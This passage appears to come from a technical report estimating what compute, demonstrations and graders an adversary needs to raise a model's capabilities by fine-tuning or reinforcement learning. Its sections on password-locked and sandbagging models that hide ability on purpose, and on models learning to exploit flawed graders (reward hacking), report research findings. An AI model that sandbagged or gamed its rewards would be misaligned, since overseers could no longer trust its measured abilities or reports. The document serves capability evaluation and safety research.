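| Run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost on Azure, $12.29 an hour | Cost on a cheap provider, $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 200 million tokens | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 22 | $270 | $44 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32,000 rollouts | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 78 | $957 | $156 |

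The supervised run uses slightly more operations but less than a third of the GPU-hours. It can still cost more if its adversary rents from Azure and the other adversary rents from the cheap provider. A limit in operations, the unit that legal compute thresholds tend to use, would count the two runs as nearly equal.

GPU-hours also depend on how well the adversary organises the work. Khatri and colleagues compared a system that alternates between sampling and updating with one that does both continuously. The two reached similar final scores, but the continuous system needed less compute because its GPUs spent less time idle. An operation count would leave out much of this saving. However, GPU-hours on different chips are not equivalent, whereas operations at least allow a comparison across hardware. Feng and colleagues matched their reinforcement-learning and supervised attacks roughly by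 hours on the same chip, which is fair to an adversary who pays by the hour. If they had matched the attacks by operations, the reinforcement-learning attack would probably have been allowed to run longer.

### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question of what additional compute buys. They trained mostly on about 53,000 mathematics problems, held out 1,000 of them, and measured the success rate on those every 100 steps with 16 attempts per problem. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

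$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{\beta}}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before training, $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the preferred recipe, ScaleRL, on the 8-billion-parameter model, the ceiling was 61%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ was 2,542 GPU-hours and $\beta$ was 1.92. On that curve, the model makes 70% of its gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, 90% by 8,000 and 97% by 16,000, so the last doubling adds only 7% of the total gain.

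The ceiling depends on the recipe. Allowing rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens raised it from 61% to 64.5% but moved the midpoint to 11,272 GPU-hours. Longer rollouts therefore look worse until the budget is large. Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 rollouts had almost the same effect. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 52% to 61%, with no extra data. Changing the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the total per step fixed made almost no difference, which gives some support for counting total rollouts when stating a budget.

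Some recipes got worse with more compute. A version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of its rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Performance usually fell when 10–15% of rollouts were cut off, and it did not recover without intervention. An adversary would keep a copy saved before the decline, so the capability $C(M,b)$ does not fall, but the extra money is wasted.

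Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model instead. They trained 63 models based on the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on over 50,000 mathematics problems, and counted compute in operations. They fitted the failure rate $F$ with a straight line on logarithmic axes:

$$\log F = -k\,\log C + E$$

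The slope $k$ is larger for larger models, so each doubling of compute removes a larger share of their remaining failures, although the improvement levels off beyond 32 billion parameters. An adversary with little compute may still do better with a smaller model, which can be trained for more steps with the same number of operations. The 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one early in training.

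The two studies imply different endpoints for the curve. Tan and colleagues' line is equivalent to $R = 1 - D/C^{k}$, where $D$ is a constant, so success approaches 100% as compute grows. Khatri and colleagues fitted a similar power law with an adjustable ceiling to their longest run. Using the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a ceiling of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%. The straight line probably describes the steep part of training well but predicts the end poorly.

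Tan and colleagues also repeated a smaller set of problems while keeping the total volume of training fixed. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but 100 caused overfitting. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' successful run of 256,000 passes over a single problem. The studies used different models and tests, and nobody seems to have worked out which difference explains the conflicting results.

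### Whether a small run predicts a large one

A small run predicts a larger one fairly well if the recipe, the model and the kind of task stay the same. Khatri and colleagues fitted the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, they fitted 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000. Three runs of one recipe gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other. Predictions can also work across model sizes. Tan and colleagues fitted models of up to 32 billion parameters and predicted the efficiency of a 72-billion-parameter model. The same type of curve also fitted Llama 3 models, though with different scores.

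Predictions for other kinds of task are less reliable. Cheng and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to their Qwen3 runs up to step 200, along with a simpler rule in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, each doubling added about 4 points for the model trained on mathematics alone and 7 for the model trained on mathematics and code. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, each doubling added only about 1 point. The two curves were almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the constant-gain rule, while the mixed run flattened out as the S-shaped curve predicted.

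For the mathematics-only run's coding result, the best-fitting S-curve had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint above a million GPU-hours, although the run used only about 4,000. The data were insufficient to locate the plateau, so the fitted ceiling is meaningless.

Comparing recipes on a small budget is also risky. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better at low compute can fall behind as compute increases. An evaluator who picks the best of several recipes after 500 GPU-hours and extends only that one could underestimate what the adversary can reach with 50,000.

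Small budgets have the opposite problem. Khatri and colleagues usually start their fits at 1,500 GPU-hours, because earlier training follows a different pattern in which rewards rise quickly and almost linearly. The example run uses 78 GPU-hours. Extending their curve down to that point would predict about 0.1% of the total gain, and Cheng and colleagues' constant-gain rule would put the AIME 2024 score below its starting value. Neither prediction is credible, because Wang and colleagues' small mathematics model gained 27 points in 20 steps without any reward. At $264 a run, an evaluator can do the run instead of predicting its result.

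The gain from training also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Training on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B's chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem in one try from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 tries per problem, the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained model only 25. Cheng and colleagues caution that this difference comes from a few rare successes. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the untrained model seldom solved, training raised the chance of a solution from 4% to 10% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. An adversary who can check answers easily may therefore gain more from repeated sampling than from training, depending on the task.

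Supervised fine-tuning can also improve a model much more for the same compute when a stronger model is available to write the demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 14% to 63%, compared with 33% for reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. At the updating rate above, the supervised run would take at most about 110 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to generate the solutions. But the supervised model got worse at many other tasks. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29% to 19%, while reinforcement learning raised the original model's score to 35%.

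### Updating only a small set of added weights

For each weight matrix $W$, LoRA trains an add-on $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, and the model uses $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, the smallest possible size for the add-on. The experiments covered two sets of mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B and a larger, harder set with Qwen3-8B. Thinking Machines Lab, which published the paper, sells LoRA training, but other researchers have had similar results. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and report that it is competitive with models trained by stronger recipes.

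According to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the post, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA uses about 67% as much compute as full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning needs three operations of roughly equal size for each weight matrix: running the text forward, passing the error signal back, and calculating how each weight should change. LoRA nearly eliminates the third because the original weights don't change, but it saves nothing on sampling. If the 67% applies to the updating term, the example run falls from 78 GPU-hours to about 73, a saving of only 7%, or $18.

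The saving in memory is more useful to an adversary. Full fine-tuning stores extra numbers for every weight, often at higher precision, and usually requires about ten times as many GPUs as sampling from the same model. LoRA requires only slightly more hardware than sampling. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates in these experiments, so an adversary may need fewer trial runs to find one that works. A budget that assumes full fine-tuning can therefore exclude someone who owns one machine big enough to run the model, even though they could train it with LoRA.

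## How the model's starting success rate changes the cost

At $264 a run, an adversary can afford to try reinforcement learning on almost any small model. How much a run achieves depends heavily on the *starting success rate* $p$, the share of rollouts that succeed before training begins.

### When a group of rollouts is informative

The group-relative update compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt whose rollouts all earn the same reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run with bug-free code in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The model could not do the task, so every rollout failed and the steps wasted compute.

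Suppose the grader only passes or fails a rollout, and each of the $G$ rollouts in a group passes independently with probability $p$. All of them pass with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The group is informative in every other case, so

$$P_{\text{informative}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula to explain why training a model to answer harmful requests safely can stall. In the paper's preliminary runs, half of the groups of eight rollouts contained only unsafe answers.

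The table applies the formula to the example run, which has 200 × 10 = 2,000 groups. It assumes that $p$ is the same for every prompt and stays constant during the run.

| Starting success rate | Chance that a group is informative | Informative groups in the run | Compute cost per informative group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99% | 1,980 | $0.13 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 1,120 | $0.24 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 297 | $0.89 |
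| 0.001 | 1.6% | 32 | $8.30 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 3 | $83 |

For the same $264, a model that succeeds a quarter of the time produces about 60 times as many informative groups as one that succeeds once in a thousand tries. The real difference is probably larger than the table shows, because a model that learns early succeeds more often and so produces more informative groups later in the run.

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that already succeeds 99% of the time also gets informative groups only 15% of the time. This low rate matters less to an adversary, who has little left to gain.

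### Where more rollouts stop helping

When $p$ is small, the chance that a group is informative is roughly $Gp$, so the whole run produces about $Np$ informative groups, which is also the expected number of successes. Changing the group size does not help, because larger groups are more likely to contain a success but the same budget buys fewer of them. At the example run's price of about 0.8 cents per rollout, one success costs around $8 when $p$ is 0.001 and $8,250 when $p$ is one in a million. At $8,250 per success, it would often be cheaper to pay somebody to write a correct answer. If $p$ is one in a billion, a million dollars of rollouts has about an 11% chance of producing a single success.

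This is why OpenAI warns about tasks with a 0% success rate. But a model that fails 128 times in a row on one prompt could still have a true success rate as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level, and at that rate 31% of groups would be informative. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, or $20 of sampling at the example run's prices. An evaluator should run this check before concluding that reinforcement learning cannot work.

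The average success rate can also be misleading. Suppose the model succeeds 25% of the time on 8 of the 200 prompts and never on the other 192. The average is 1%, but the run produces only 79 informative groups, not the 297 it would produce if every prompt had a 1% success rate. The adversary could find the eight prompts with one round of sampling, which costs about $21, and train only on them. Nearly all of his 2,000 groups would then be informative, but what the model learns on those eight prompts might not carry over to the rest.

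A high starting rate can also come from luck. On a question with four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time. By the formula, 99% of its groups are informative, but the reward in those groups goes mostly to lucky guesses. OpenAI tells customers to make tasks hard to guess, for instance by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

Two models with the same starting rate can respond very differently to the same training, as the two OLMo copies that started at 3.5% did. The starting rate predicts when a run will fail better than it predicts how well a run will succeed.

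A run without informative groups may still change the model. Many recipes include a term that encourages varied output, and this term still affects training when the rewards cancel out. Chen and colleagues prove that in this case training spreads probability more evenly over the answers the model already gives. In their runs, unsafe answers stayed frequent and became more diverse. A similar term raised the score of Wang and colleagues' small mathematics model, but that model could already solve many of the problems.

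### Partial credit

If every rollout fails, a grader that gives partial credit can still score better failures above worse ones. In programming, the usual method is to reward the share of test cases a program passes.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a Flash game about sorting robots. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so the model could not have seen any during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none in 128 tries each. Training on 742 puzzles with a pass/fail reward produced no improvement. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

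The researchers then switched back to the pass/fail reward, starting from the partly trained model. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Each step used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 prompts. If the success rate was 0.01% after the warm-up, the model produced about one complete solution every 13 steps, which would explain the long wait. The 550 steps before the jump used about 420,000 rollouts, 13 times as many as the example run. An evaluator who stopped after 500 steps would have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

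Saving successful solutions and reusing them in later groups made the jump happen earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final score. Partial credit also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, but the model never solved a puzzle completely.

Partial credit makes less difference when the model can already solve some of the tasks. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), partial credit sped up the early training of a 7-billion-parameter model but did not improve its final performance. The runs with partial credit and with a pass/fail reward agreed on 97% of about 3,500 training tasks, with both solving 2,650 and both failing 774. Partial credit saves such a model some rollouts, whereas the Manufactoria model did not improve within its budget without it.

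Partial credit mainly requires labour from the adversary, because someone has to write checks that measure real progress. Some automatic substitutes don't work when the starting success rate is zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested one that scores each reasoning step by sampling several continuations from before and after it and comparing how often they succeed. If no continuation succeeds, every step scores zero. The extra sampling made each training round about five times slower, and the model learned nothing from it.

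### Easier tasks first

Prakash and Buvanesh trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a simple search problem, in which it sees a list of connections in a star-shaped network and has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With three branches of three nodes, the model's starting success rate was about 20%, and all four reinforcement-learning methods they tried solved the task. With ten branches of ten nodes, the starting success rate was zero and all four methods failed, including three that the researchers chose because they should help when rewards are rare.

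Then they made half of the training set easier problems, with five branches of five nodes, and ordinary reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward solved the hard version too. Mixing in networks with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, did not help. The model learned the easy half, and its average reward got stuck near 0.5. With two branches, for example, it learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which does not work when there are ten. A mixture of all four kinds of problem did work, so the trainer does not have to guess the right difficulty.

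Sun and colleagues got a similar result with Manufactoria. They trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on the target family, which was about matching patterns. The model nearly mastered the target when the intermediate puzzles were also about patterns, but its performance levelled off at a low level when they were about comparing numbers.

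Easier tasks add to the cost in three ways. They have to be built, which is cheap with a puzzle generator but may be expensive for realistic work. They also use up rollouts. In the four-way mixture, only a quarter of the rollouts attempted the target task. And if the first choice of easier tasks fails, the adversary has to pay for another run. Each of Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments could take up to 24 hours on four H100 chips, or about $325 at $3.39 per chip-hour. Both studies used synthetic puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could adjust. Prakash and Buvanesh say it is an open question whether their result extends to mathematics or programming.

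*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that any guidance that lifts $p$ from zero to a positive value makes informative groups possible. These groups can still be too rare to help much on a limited budget. Lifting $p$ to 0.0001 would give the example run only three informative groups.

### A few demonstrations, and why the budget needs two units

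A trainer can also raise the starting success rate with demonstrations, either by fine-tuning on them first or by showing them to the model during training. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) add worked examples to the training prompts at random, with a probability that starts high and falls to zero. They report higher success rates on five reasoning tasks with two families of models, and also apply the method to Q, a specialised programming language that looks very different from common ones. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) instead combines training on a few demonstrations with training on the model's own rollouts, and gradually reduces the weight of the demonstrations.

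Putting demonstrations in the prompt costs little. If half of the example run's rollouts included a 4,000-token demonstration, processing the extra tokens during rollouts and updates would take about 10 GPU-hours, or $33. Obtaining good demonstrations is the expensive part, especially in subjects where few people can write them.

One unit is not enough for such a run. Suppose a model starts at $p = 0.001$, and fine-tuning on ten demonstrations raises this to 0.25. The example run then yields 1,980 informative groups instead of 32. Without the demonstrations, the adversary would need about 2 million rollouts, or $16,500 of compute, to get as many informative groups. The ten demonstrations therefore save him about $16,000. If the model already started at 0.25, they might save him almost nothing.

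The number of rollouts that a demonstration replaces depends on the model, so an evaluator cannot use a fixed conversion rate to combine the two into a single total. In a run with ten demonstrations and 32,000 rollouts, the demonstrations make the rollouts useful, but the rollouts use nearly all of the compute. A budget for a mixed run should therefore give both numbers, along with the success rate before and after the warm start.

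*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a reason to expect this. It argues that rewards alone can amplify behaviour that is rare but within the model's reach, while behaviour the model has no basis for requires new information, tools or a different way of learning. Opponents reply that reinforcement learning sometimes finds strategies no human demonstrated. The paper accepts this but attributes these cases to whatever brought the strategy within reach. Sun and colleagues' result is consistent with both views, since the pass/fail reward eventually taught the model to solve the puzzles, but only after partial credit had produced the first successes.

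### Recovering a capability that someone has hidden

Researchers can compare learning from demonstrations with learning from rewards most cleanly when they know in advance that the model has the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues ensured this in 2024 by training password-locked models, which imitated a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. How badly the locked model performed strongly affected learning from rewards but barely affected learning from demonstrations, as long as the demonstrations were good.

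Expert iteration, with 640 answers per round, keeps the best 64 and fine-tunes the model on those. If fewer than 10% of the answers are correct, it fills the remaining places with wrong answers picked at random. At a starting rate of 1%, the model would train on about 6 correct answers and 58 wrong ones. A second method generated two answers to each of 1,100 problems in each of 12 rounds, or 26,400 answers in all, and learned from the pairs in which the two answers scored differently.

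Both recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining bugs, but not in mathematics, where the locked model started out too weak. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, training with rewards recovered nothing. Training with added medium-quality demonstrations often reached high performance in fewer steps than training with rewards alone.

These results probably overstate how well reinforcement learning works. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so the locked model sometimes produced a decent answer by chance. They warn that real models with hidden abilities may not do so. Withholding a behaviour also lowers a model's measured starting success rate.

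Newer studies have focused on demonstrations and on methods that need no training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute with colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and another had to identify which ones were underperforming on purpose. Two were, both based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from a stronger model fully recovered the hidden ability in both.

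On a set of hacking puzzles, training on the demonstration raised one model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training had done more than remove the lock. It also raised the scores of some honest models, by 10 points in one case on hard science questions, so a large gain did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The second team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to try this training on tasks that involve tools.

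"One demonstration" also understates the training and testing involved. The team trained on the same transcript for many passes, tested the model repeatedly, and kept the version that scored best. The choice of task also mattered. The model that underperformed only on the hacking puzzles did not improve on them after training on anything else, whereas the model that underperformed across tasks improved on most of them after training on almost any one.

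Other methods intervene directly on the network. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that targeting particular attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier text, reveals hidden ability with little effect on accuracy when the model answers honestly. The paper compares this with supervised fine-tuning, which it describes as strong and needing only a few correct demonstrations. The researchers tuned the settings of every method on the same 400 held-out questions, so even an intervention that needs no demonstrations uses data.

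*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) changes a model's internal activations while it runs, without fine-tuning it. Across eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this method matched fine-tuning on demonstrations. On models that other researchers had locked and published, it recovered 99% of the hidden performance in one Mistral model and 94% in another, but only 44% in a Gemma model. An adversary using this method would need no training steps or training rollouts, so a budget that counts only those would total zero.

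## What a grader costs and how its errors raise the budget

In the example run, a small program compares each answer with a key, so the grading term $g$ in the cost formula is close to zero. Many tasks have no such key, so the adversary needs a more expensive grader. That grader will make mistakes, so he must also pay for more rollouts.

### Five kinds of grader

The table shows the cost of five kinds of grader for the example run of 200 prompts and 32,000 rollouts. The figures are illustrative assumptions, not market prices. Specialists earn $100 an hour and take ten minutes to write a reference answer, an hour to write tests or a rubric, and six minutes to grade a rollout. A processor core costs 5 cents an hour. The physical test costs $100 and checks whether a concrete mix proposed by the model is strong enough, which engineers normally measure after 28 days.

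| Grader | Design cost | Cost per rollout | Cost of the run | Delay per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text match | $3,300, or nothing if a key exists | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Under a second |
| Code that checks a result | $20,000, or nothing if tests exist | Up to 0.2 cents | Up to $53 | Up to 2 minutes |
| Language model with a rubric | $20,000, or a few dollars if a model writes the rubrics | 0.15 cents | $48 | Seconds to minutes |
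| Human expert | $4,000 for a week spent writing instructions | $10 | $320,000 | Hours to days |
| Physical test | Depends on the laboratory | $100 | $3.2 million | 28 days |

Text matching takes little compute but often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that rule-based checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Acceptance also depends on settings, with four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepting between 54% and 95% of the same answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

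Graders that run a program against tests tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong programs that pass an incomplete set of tests. The time limit in the table comes from Microsoft's guide to its Azure OpenAI service, which limits a code grader to one processor core and two minutes, with no network access.

A rubric is a list of criteria, and a language model decides whether the rollout meets each one. The $48 assumes a grader the size of the model in training, which reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500 per rollout. If it checks 12 criteria in 12 separate calls without caching, grading costs about $570, more than twice the cost of the rest of the run. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes reducing this cost by checking criteria with code where possible and sending only the rest to a model.

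Human experts cost about 1,200 times as much per rollout as the computing. Ten of them would need eight working weeks to grade the example run. They can also disagree, and OpenAI advises customers to check, before using its service for a task, that experts working independently reach the same answer.

A physical test can delay training far more than the others because each update has to wait for the results of the previous one. With 28-day tests, the example run takes 280 days if the adversary splits it into 10 steps and almost eight years if he splits it into 100.

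### How errors raise the number of rollouts

Suppose a grader passes a share $t$ of good rollouts and a share $f$ of bad ones. A perfect grader has $t = 1$ and $f = 0$, so good rollouts earn 1 more than bad ones. With an imperfect grader, they earn on average only $t - f$ more. The random error in an average over $n$ rollouts shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To keep the smaller difference equally clear against the random error, the adversary has to increase $\sqrt{n}$ by a factor of $1/(t-f)$, so

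$$\frac{N_{\text{imperfect}}}{N_{\text{perfect}}}\approx\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the factor is $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.6$. The example run would need 50,000 rollouts instead of 32,000, and the computing would cost about $410. With $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.3$, the factor is $1/0.4^2 \approx 6$, so the run would need 200,000 rollouts and the computing would cost about $1,650. The grading bill grows by the same factor.

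This is an approximation, and it assumes that:

- the errors are random, so the model cannot learn to cause them;
- $t$ and $f$ stay the same throughout training;
- random error in the rewards is what limits learning;
- the imperfect grader's rewards vary about as much as a perfect grader's, which is true if the model succeeds about half the time and the two kinds of error are equally common.

The squared rule has partial theoretical support. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) proves that the number of extra samples grows no faster than $1/(t-f)^2$. However, the proof is for Q-learning, an older method that estimates the value of each action, and it assumes that the trainer knows the error rates and corrects for them.

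*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a linear rule for group-relative training, in which learning speed is proportional to $t - f$. Training with a grader at $t - f = 0.5$ therefore takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one, rather than the four times given by the squared rule. For the two worked cases, the linear rule gives factors of 1.25 and 2.5. The rule describes the average course of training and leaves out the random error from sampling a limited number of rollouts, which the paper models separately. It should therefore fit runs with very large batches better, while the squared rule should fit runs in which random error dominates. Under both rules, the model learns nothing when $t = f$. In the paper's experiments on Python tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model got worse with training when $t$ was below $f$.

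The last assumption in the list fails when the model rarely succeeds. If $p$ is the success rate and $q = f + (t-f)p$ is the share of rollouts that the grader passes, a fuller version of the rule is

$$\frac{N_{\text{imperfect}}}{N_{\text{perfect}}}\approx\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}\cdot\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}$$

At $p = 0.05$, a grader that passes 90% of good rollouts and 10% of bad ones ($t = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$) needs about 4 times as many rollouts as a perfect grader, and one with $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.3$ needs nearly 30 times as many. Most of the increase comes from passing bad rollouts. A grader that fails 10% of good rollouts but never passes a bad one needs only about 12% more rollouts than a perfect grader, while one that passes every good rollout and 10% of bad ones needs more than three times as many. Gupta and Joshi note that in Rad and colleagues' experiments with $t - f = 0.3$, the model solved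 16.0% of problems when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong passes, compared with 20.8% with a perfect grader.

The simple rule gives the following factors for three math graders covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Cai, Wang and colleagues studied the first two in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). The third is a reward model, a network trained to score answers.

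| Grader | $t$ | $f$ | $t-f$ | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
| Language model | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 4.0 times |
| AceMath-7B-RM reward model | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 2.9 times |

A more accurate grader can therefore be cheaper overall. In the example run, compute costs about 0.8 cents per rollout. Using the language model in the table as grader adds 0.15 cents, which brings each rollout to about 1 cent, and the adversary needs four times as many rollouts as with an error-free grader. A grader with $t - f = 0.9$ could cost 2.3 cents per rollout, about 15 times as much as the language model, and the total cost would be the same.

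### What experiments find

In some experiments, random errors did less harm than the squared rule suggests. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 Python problems and reversed the test results for a random share of the groups. With 30% of the groups reversed, which corresponds to the case with $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.3$, the model's score late in training was about 2 percentage points below the 89% it reached with correct results in the same number of steps. At 40%, the score fell substantially.

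Reversing the rewards for a whole group is a mild error because they still rank its rollouts consistently, either correctly or exactly backwards. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the rewards for 10% of individual rollouts, the best score fell from 90% to 86%. The effect also depends on the model. In studies that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a Qwen2.5 model still reached 72% on MATH500 with 40% of the rewards reversed, compared with 76% without errors, but a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% reversed.

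Cai and colleagues showed that a trainer who knows the grader's error rates can adjust the updates to compensate for them. One of their two corrections needs only the rate of wrong rejections, which the trainer can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second grader. Gupta and Joshi found a gain of only 1 to 3 points with real graders. The correction also failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes.

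### Reward hacking

The squared rule fails completely when the model can learn to trigger the grader's errors. This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the task. Training makes any rewarded behaviour more likely, so a kind of wrong answer that the grader occasionally rewarded at the start can become the model's usual answer.

In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues built a checker for arithmetic problems that wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python". After training, the model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly. Language models used as graders have similar weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, some approve an answer that consists of a single colon.

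A hacked run adds to the *search cost*, the resources spent on trial and failed runs before the one that succeeds. If a share $h$ of runs end in hacking and the adversary has to discard them, a usable run costs on average $1/(1-h)$ times as much as a single run. Li and colleagues (also in Gupta and Joshi's survey) used a language model to grade answers to competition mathematics problems as pass or fail, and 5 of 10 runs collapsed, most of them into empty answers. At that rate, if a single run costs $264, a usable one costs $528 on average, before any repairs to the grader. They then trained the grader to reject the tricks it had accepted, which prevented the collapses, but a fresh search found new tricks that worked 9% to 31% of the time.

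Hacking can be hard for the adversary to notice because the grader's score still rises. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made hacking measurable by adding a bonus to a rubric grader's score whenever an answer had a particular irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight such settings, starting after 68 to 478 steps. It exploited features sooner if they tended to occur in good answers from the beginning. In the other two settings, the feature was probably too rare for the model to find, just as a model can't learn a task it never solves.

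In the worst case, training lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' rubrics, from 42.8 to 36.1. Training with the same grader but no bonus instead raised the score to 47.4. An adversary who looked only at the reward would have paid for a run that made the model worse.

Checking rollouts with a trusted grader helps, but it brings back the expense the cheap grader was supposed to avoid. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, preventing collapse required a trusted grader on every second step. Using the human expert in the table for those checks would cost $160,000 for the example run. Repairs are sometimes cheap, though. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated procedure fixed 9 of 11 coding tasks with exploitable tests for $3.60 in total.

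### Rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that training with automatic checks fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify the answer. The main alternative is to have a language model grade answers against a rubric.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and another 1,000 for testing. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, was the grader during reinforcement learning.

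| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Same, but the grader also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria did as well as human-written ones, so the adversary may be able to avoid most of the $20,000 design cost. He still needs good reference answers, because the score dropped by about 4 points without them.

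These gains may partly reflect hacking, since Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to evaluate the trained models. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields, but costs substantially more to run.

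Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each grader. Every 25 steps they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The grader's own score kept rising, but the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, and the HealthBench score rose until the end.

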